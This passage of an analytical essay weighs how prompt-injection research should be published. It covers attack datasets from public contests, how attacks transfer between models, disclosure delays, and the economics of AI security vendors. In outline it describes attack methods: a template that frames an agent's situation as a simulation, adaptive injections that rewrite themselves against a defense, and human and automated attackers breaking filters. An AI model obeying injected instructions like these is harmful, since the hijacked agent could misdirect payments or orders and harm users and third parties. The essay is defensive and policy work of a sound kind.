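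Nobody knows *A*, *B* or *r* for a real attack, so the formula can't settle an actual case, but it is more useful for comparing the parts of one publication. Suppose an article describes what an agent did but leaves out the attack string. It adds 2 attackers to the original 10, and it leads enough firms to restrict their agents' permissions that the attack's success falls by 30%. Harm drops from 10 to 8.4. Now suppose the article also printed the string. There would be 40 new attackers instead of 2, and the attack's success would fall by 35% instead of 30%, because a few more developers could test their agents. Harm would rise to 32.5. In this example, the researcher should publish the finding and withhold the string, an option they would miss if they considered only whether to publish the whole article.

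The formula also leaves out benefits unrelated to stopping this particular attack, such as better science. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude these from their framework too, and they warn that the framework should be only one input to a decision about publishing.

### What contest organizers have released

Most of the large collections of attack strings come from public contests, and the early ones were released in full or nearly in full. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 adversarial prompts. The organizers published them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Toyer and colleagues released 563,349 attacks from their game, leaving out only a few that broke its terms of service. They included timestamps and player identifiers, so other researchers can trace how a player developed a successful attack over several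 attempts.

The organizers of a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, released 137,063 chats in which attackers tried to get a secret out of a chatbot. In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, they acknowledge that someone could use the chats to develop stronger attacks or to train a model that breaks defenses automatically. They released the chats anyway because they thought such a narrow dataset posed very little risk.

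*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a Microsoft contest with a more realistic target, an email assistant. Microsoft still released the platform, the attacks and its annotations, and withheld only a classifier that it uses in production.

Other contests that targeted agents were more restrictive. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute report a contest with 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes. They selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark, ART. They said they would publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to prevent misuse and overfitting.

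Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, kept their strongest attacks private and released weaker ones. Players of a game run by the security company Lakera wrote 194,331 attacks on ten simulated agents, and 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful attacks on seven models and picked the best seven for each agent at each of three levels of defense. These 210 private attacks, which form the b3 benchmark, averaged 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the attacker fully achieved the goal, while the public attacks averaged 0.18. The researchers also said they were contacting every affected model provider before the release to allow time for a fix.

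| Contest or benchmark | Target | Attack strings anyone can get | What is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt (2023) | Chatbot prompts | Over 600,000 | No restriction announced |
| Tensor Trust (2024) | Simulated bank accounts | 563,349 | A few that broke the game's terms |
| SaTML contest (2024) | Chatbots with a secret | All, within 137,063 chats | No restriction announced |
| LLMail-Inject (2025) | Email assistant | All | One production classifier |
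| ART (2025) | Agents in 44 scenarios | Test cases, in a planned release | The leaderboard |
| b3 (2025) | Ten simulated agents | The weaker ones | The best 210 |
| Arena (2026) | Agents in 41 scenarios | 95, all against Qwen | Everything else, with different access for labs and governments |

The two most restricted collections, b3 and the Arena's, come from Lakera and Gray Swan, which sell AI security and can profit from having attacks that others lack. But those collections also contain some of the strongest attacks on recent agents, which is a good safety reason to restrict them. The table doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Microsoft also has a large security business, yet it released its collection in full.

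Some researchers publish the program that generates attacks. *PIArena* (2026) presents an open platform with an attack that rewrites its injections in response to a defense's feedback. Keeping a list of attack strings private gives less protection once anyone can download a program that writes new ones.

### Why the Arena released only attacks on Qwen

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena based its release on transfer, which is when an attack developed against one model also succeeds against another. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each once on all 13 competition models and two others.

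Only 44 of these attacks had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Between 44% and 81% of those 44 worked on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none worked on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a vulnerable model. They acknowledge that some of the transfer may have occurred because participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model to others. But the same pattern had appeared a year earlier in the ART contest, where attacks on resistant models transferred best.

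These results make a good case for withholding the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5. They don't justify releasing everything that worked on Qwen, since many of those attacks also worked on other models. The benchmark has 276 attacks on Qwen, and the organizers published 95 that had failed on every closed model.

That is a sensible filter, but a single failed run is weak evidence that an attack doesn't transfer. Attacks often failed when the researchers reran them, even on the models those attacks had originally beaten. An attack that works 10% of the time on each of the competition's nine closed models would still have a 39% chance (0.9^9) of failing one run on all nine and passing the filter. The 95 attacks may also work on other open models, because the filter considered only closed ones.

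Each participating lab received only the attacks on its own models and on open ones. OpenAI therefore would not get the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, although these were among the most likely to work on OpenAI's models. Anthropic would have them, and so would the British and American institutes, which received everything. Giving labs attacks on a competitor's product is awkward, but the institutes could at least pass on to each lab the attacks that also work on its models.

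Withholding attack strings also has less effect if the people who wrote them can share them. The Arena's participants still know their own attacks, regardless of its release terms. The most widely reusable template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks based on it. Dziemian and colleagues describe the template only in outline to prevent misuse, but their appendix prints a simplified example of the same approach.

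### The costs of restricting access

Restricting access to attack strings makes results harder to check. Anyone can run the b3 code, but only with the public attacks, which score about a third as high on average as the private ones, so models will look safer than they did in the original test. Bazinska and colleagues found that their ranking of models was fairly stable when they selected different attacks, but that attack quality affected it most. Without the private attacks, outsiders can't vary quality at the upper end, where it matters. Microsoft's missing classifier causes a smaller problem of the same kind, since nobody else can fully repeat the tests that used it.

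Organizers can reduce this problem without publishing the strings by letting an independent institute rerun a sample. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private file, so that anyone who gets access later can confirm that it hasn't changed. But a fingerprint would not show that the original selection was fair.

Restricting access also favors insiders. A large lab that took part in the Arena can train on thousands of successful attacks, while a small company building its own model has only the 95 that are public. Restricting access may still protect more people than equal access would, because the large labs have most of the users, but it makes competing on security harder for new companies.

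Someone also has to decide who gets access. Gray Swan offers to run its full benchmark on request, so outsiders can get a score without seeing the attacks, but the company may have a commercial interest in which requests it accepts and on what terms. A government institute has no product to sell, but it may favor domestic companies. Publishing the rules for access and the reasons for each refusal would help with both problems.

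The case for restriction also weakens as models age. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the 2,679 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% worked, but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The organizers could rerun each private attack several times on current models every few months and release the ones that no longer work. Researchers would get a growing archive of real attacks, few of which would still be useful to attackers. The main exception would be attacks on open models, which people can keep running for years.

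### How long to wait

Delays before publication have varied widely. Brave gave Perplexity 26 days before publishing its first attack on the Comet browser, Khan gave Cline's makers 39 days, and Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days for the attack on Word. Aim waited about five months to publish EchoLeak. Only EchoLeak had been completely fixed by publication, so a longer wait doesn't guarantee a fix. A long wait can also be harmful. The break-in at Cline came 27 days after Khan's report, by which time a two-week deadline would have expired.

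A critic of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 for several months told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay for ordinary software is often about a month. He and another master's student had rebuilt the model and released their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. A delay protects people only until someone else finds or rebuilds the same thing. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, combined a delay with selective access. Researchers could request the larger versions by email, and several months later the team released them to everyone.

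Deciding how long to wait is harder when many vendors share a weakness, as the transfer results suggest they often do. The researcher has to warn more vendors, and any of them might leak the attack. If each vendor had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five vendors and 64% with 50. The slowest vendor could also delay publication indefinitely, while the other vendors' customers remain unaware of the risk.

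*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a shared reporting system that includes coordination centers for flaws that transfer across many developers' systems. A center could test which products are vulnerable, so that the researcher would not have to send the full attack to every company that might be affected. It could also set one deadline for all the companies and check their fixes, because vendors sometimes announce incomplete ones. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a post accompanying the paper, calls on AI developers to invest in what outside researchers need.

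The deadline should depend on what the vendors can do about the attack. If they all need to close the same gap in a link filter, a month or two seems reasonable, with an extension only for a vendor that can show progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the researcher should publish sooner so that customers can at least switch off the affected feature.

No final fix exists for a general attack string, so a researcher who waited for one would never publish. The researcher can publish the finding early, with advice on limiting permissions, and withhold the string until the affected vendors have trained new models and repeated tests show that it rarely works on them. Those steps could take several months, and the string might never become safe to print if it still works on open models that people download once and never update.

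## Whether this work would be done without safety-motivated researchers

Some people study prompt injection mainly to reduce large-scale harm from AI. Others do it to protect a product, sell a defense or publish a paper. If companies and other academics would produce the same benchmarks and attacks anyway, safety-motivated researchers could do more good by working on something else.

### The case that vendors will pay

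Funders often ask how neglected a problem is, because an extra researcher usually adds more where few people are working. Prompt injection is not very neglected, because vendors have a commercial reason to work on it whether or not they care about AI safety. A vendor will struggle to sell an agent that handles payments if a stranger's email can redirect the money.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted ten papers on robustness, which includes resistance to attacks, among 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney and colleagues think the companies do more of this work than the count suggests, because publishing a defense can help attackers and because companies need robust systems to sell AI for high-stakes uses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning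 Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, also judged that robustness to attacks was not neglected. It added that this attention had brought only modest progress, which is a second reason to expect little from one more researcher.

Investors are paying for defenses too. HiddenLayer, which protects AI systems while they run, raised $100 million (Arghire, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, 2026). On the same day, AIR Security announced $50 million in funding for a firewall that checks agents' add-ons for malicious instructions (Townsend, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, 2026).

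This argument is strong for defenses that a company can sell or build into its own model, but weaker for open tests and published attacks, because a vendor that keeps its robustness work private protects only its own customers.

### Being secure and seeming secure

Vendors gain from seeming secure as well as from being secure, and buyers can't easily tell the difference. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzed this problem using the example of used cars. Suppose buyers would pay $100 a month for a secure agent and $60 for an insecure one, and the agents cost $90 and $50 to provide. If half the agents on sale are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average, $80. Vendors of secure agents would lose $10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Only insecure agents remain and the price falls to $60, even though buyers would have paid for security if they could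 recognize it.

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) applies Akerlof's argument to software. Vendors may say their products are secure, but buyers have little reason to believe them, so buyers won't pay extra for security and vendors have less reason to invest in it.

Prompt injection filters fit this description well. When the security company Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, it said Lakera's product detects over 98% of attacks. A buyer needs to know which attacks that figure covers. In the Gemini tests by Nasr and colleagues, for example, PIGuard stopped every static attack but usually failed against their adaptive search, and a seller could truthfully have advertised either result.

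Akerlof's car dealers know which cars are bad, but the seller of an agent may not know how well it would withstand a new attack. Schulhoff goes further in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, saying that no one understands AI security. He runs a platform for crowdsourced attacks, so he benefits if buyers distrust other companies' assurances, but the record of broken defenses gives buyers good reason to distrust them.

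Mick McNeil, who heads the agent company Deliverance AI, said that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, 2026). But if a bank stays accountable for its agents' failures, the vendor bears less of the cost. Anderson and Moore describe how British banks grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud when they could usually blame customers for disputed cash machine withdrawals. A large bank can protect itself by writing penalties into its contract with an agent vendor, but a small firm or a private user usually can't.

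Open tests would help buyers, but they are a public good, so the market tends to supply too few. Suppose a benchmark costs $500,000 to build and is worth $200,000 to each of ten vendors. Together they would gain $2 million, but none would build it alone. They could share the cost, but a vendor that expects to come last in a public comparison may prefer that nobody runs one.

Delaney and colleagues similarly worry that companies may design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and they note that paying outside testers only partly solves this. They therefore want governments and philanthropists to support evaluations regardless of how much the companies spend. They were discussing tests for dangerous abilities and misaligned goals, but the same incentives apply to a vendor's tests for prompt injection.

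### Who does the open work

Vendors also take part in open testing, as the table shows for five of the best-known projects, so this reply is incomplete.

| Project | Who carried it out | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (2024) | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | Swiss public funding for two of the designers |
| ART contest (2025) | Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute | The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs |
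| b3 (2025) | Lakera, with two researchers from the UK institute | Mostly Lakera staff |
| Study of twelve defenses (2025) | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with universities and contest organizers | Mostly lab staff |
| Arena (2026) | Gray Swan, with labs and two government institutes | The UK institute and labs |

Universities or government institutes took part in all five projects in the table, and AI labs paid for or worked on three. The table leaves out projects that vendors ran largely by themselves. For example, Microsoft released all the attacks from its email contest, and Amazon researchers built the benchmark of corrupted refunds and similar tasks.

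Philanthropists have a smaller visible role. AgentDojo won a $50,000 first prize in a safety benchmark competition run by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. AgentDojo was already widely used by then, so the prize probably did more to encourage later benchmarks than to produce this one.

Public testing is cheap compared with commercial defense. The ART contest had a prize pool of $171,800, with the UK institute as its main sponsor. With the $40,000 for the Arena and the $20,000 for the contest in the study of twelve defenses, prizes total about $232,000, less than 0.2% of what HiddenLayer and AIR Security raised. The comparison is rough because prizes exclude staff time and the cost of running models, while the start-ups will spend their money over several years on much besides research. Still, it suggests that a modest grant could pay for a noticeable share of the public contests but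 would make little difference to the market for defenses.

The study of twelve defenses is the best evidence that vendors are willing to expose their own faults. Nine of its fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One of the defenses they broke was Model Armor, a filter that Google sells.

The paper also records who did what, which is rare evidence of what would have happened without particular people. Milad Nasr of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic proposed using reinforcement learning to attack the defenses, and three people at Google DeepMind independently suggested something similar. If Nasr and Carlini had not worked on this, Google's staff might well have developed the attack, though they might not have published it. Two organizers of HackAPrompt and a professor at ETH Zurich proposed testing the defenses with human attackers. Together, the human attackers did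 better than the automated search, so people outside these companies supplied an important part of the result.

Lab staff may do work that a profit motive would not have produced. Some people join AI labs because they worry about AI risks, and a lab may let them publish partly to keep them. Delaney and colleagues left employees' values out of their analysis because it was unclear how those values affect a company's research choices, and because companies may become more driven by profit. Without safety-motivated researchers, the labs would lose staff too, and nobody knows how many of the published attacks would still exist.

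### When a larger company buys the testers

Larger companies have been buying the start-ups that do some of this work. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives that price as an estimate and lists other deals, including Cato Networks' purchase of Aim, the start-up that found EchoLeak. SecurityWeek counted 426 security deals in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

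A new owner could reasonably decide that attacks are worth more if kept private. In its announcement, Check Point advertises more than 80 million adversarial patterns from Lakera's game as a strength of the product. The attacks collected for the b3 benchmark are about 0.2% of that number.

Lakera kept publishing after Check Point bought it, however. The b3 paper gives a Check Point email address for its corresponding author. The team withheld its strongest attacks, but researchers unaffected by an acquisition have done the same. Bazinska and colleagues also put the code in a public collection that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, which makes the code harder for Check Point to withdraw.

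OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different concern, because Promptfoo makes a widely used open-source tool for attacking AI applications, including those built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it would keep developing the open-source project, and Promptfoo promised to maintain it. Anyone can inspect the code, so OpenAI would risk being caught if it deliberately weakened the tool. Other changes, such as adding new attacks to the paid product first, would be harder to notice.

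These cases are too few and too recent to show a trend. A proper check, which nobody seems to have done, would compare how many attacks, datasets and code updates each start-up published in the two years before and after its sale, and look at whether it still published attacks on its new owner's products.

### Does better resistance speed up deployment?

Even useful work on prompt injection might do harm if it leads companies to give agents more power sooner. People who think AI is already developing too fast may not want to remove one of the main obstacles to using agents in banks and hospitals.

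Some of the people funding and doing this work want to remove the security barrier to deploying agents. CAISI ends its account of the Arena by hoping that agents can enter "economically valuable settings where security is a prerequisite". Delaney and colleagues say that robustness makes AI more useful mainly by allowing higher-stakes uses.

Wider use of agents can cancel out better security, even if prompt injection is the only harm that counts. If a defense halves the attack success rate but companies then run three times as many agents, successful attacks rise by half. In general, a defense that cuts the success rate by a fraction *r* reduces the number of successful attacks only if use grows by a factor of less than 1 / (1 − *r*). A fivefold increase in use would cancel out an 80% cut.

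In at least one case, a security test accompanied a wider rollout. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it cited a test in which no injection had succeeded. But Anthropic had hired the testers, so this is a better example of what vendors' private testing can do than of what open research does. Anthropic might also have changed the default without the test.

The opposing view is that companies deploy agents whether or not the agents are secure. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organizations were experimenting with agents, and participants in their own contest successfully attacked every model tested. The survey gives this view only limited support, since a company may be experimenting because it doesn't yet trust agents with real work.

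Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that no agent is secure against these attacks and that most developers are pretending the problem isn't there. Rehberger attributes this to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance", in which an organization that ignores a safety rule and gets away with it comes to treat the violation as normal, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it does serious economic damage. These are the judgments of experienced observers, who did not measure how much security affects companies' decisions.

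If companies would deploy insecure agents anyway, making the agents more secure mostly reduces harm. Published failures may also hold deployment back. Bargury argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that vendors won't delay powerful features for safety unless the public is watching. Microsoft restricted Copilot after EchoLeak, and Anthropic restricted auto mode after Rehberger's report, but neither company withdrew its product. Anthropic didn't present its change as a response to Rehberger.

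The deployment objection and the neglectedness argument also weaken each other, so a critic can't fairly use both against the same defense. If vendors would soon have found the defense themselves, publishing it adds little security but hardly speeds up deployment either. If they wouldn't have found it, publishing it may speed up deployment, but the work wasn't redundant.

### What vendors would leave undone

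The table gives a rough judgment of what vendors would do without safety-motivated researchers.

| Contribution | Would vendors do it anyway? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training their own models to resist | Almost certainly | Their customers benefit directly |
| Building filters to sell | Almost certainly | Investors already fund this |
| Inventing automated attacks | Probably, but they might not publish them | Staff at several labs had similar ideas |
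| Breaking other groups' defenses in public | Sometimes | Lab staff have done it, with outside help |
| Comparing named vendors on the same test | Less likely | Most vendors in a ranking will not come first |
| Retesting another vendor's fix | Rarely, unless they compete with it | Brave did this to Perplexity |
| Repairing a shared benchmark | Rarely | Everyone benefits, and the work earns little credit |
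| Measuring harm to people who aren't customers | Least likely | The victims don't pay the vendor |

Commercial testing could easily miss harm to people who aren't customers. In StakeBench's simulated shop, attacks on sellers succeeded most often, but a company selling a shopping agent earns its money from shoppers. Its agent could steer orders away from honest sellers while still satisfying every paying user, so customers wouldn't demand a test for this even if they fully understood prompt injection.

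A safety-motivated researcher who builds another general-purpose filter competes with companies that have tens of millions of dollars to spend. They could do more by maintaining a shared benchmark, as CAISI's staff did when they repaired AgentDojo.
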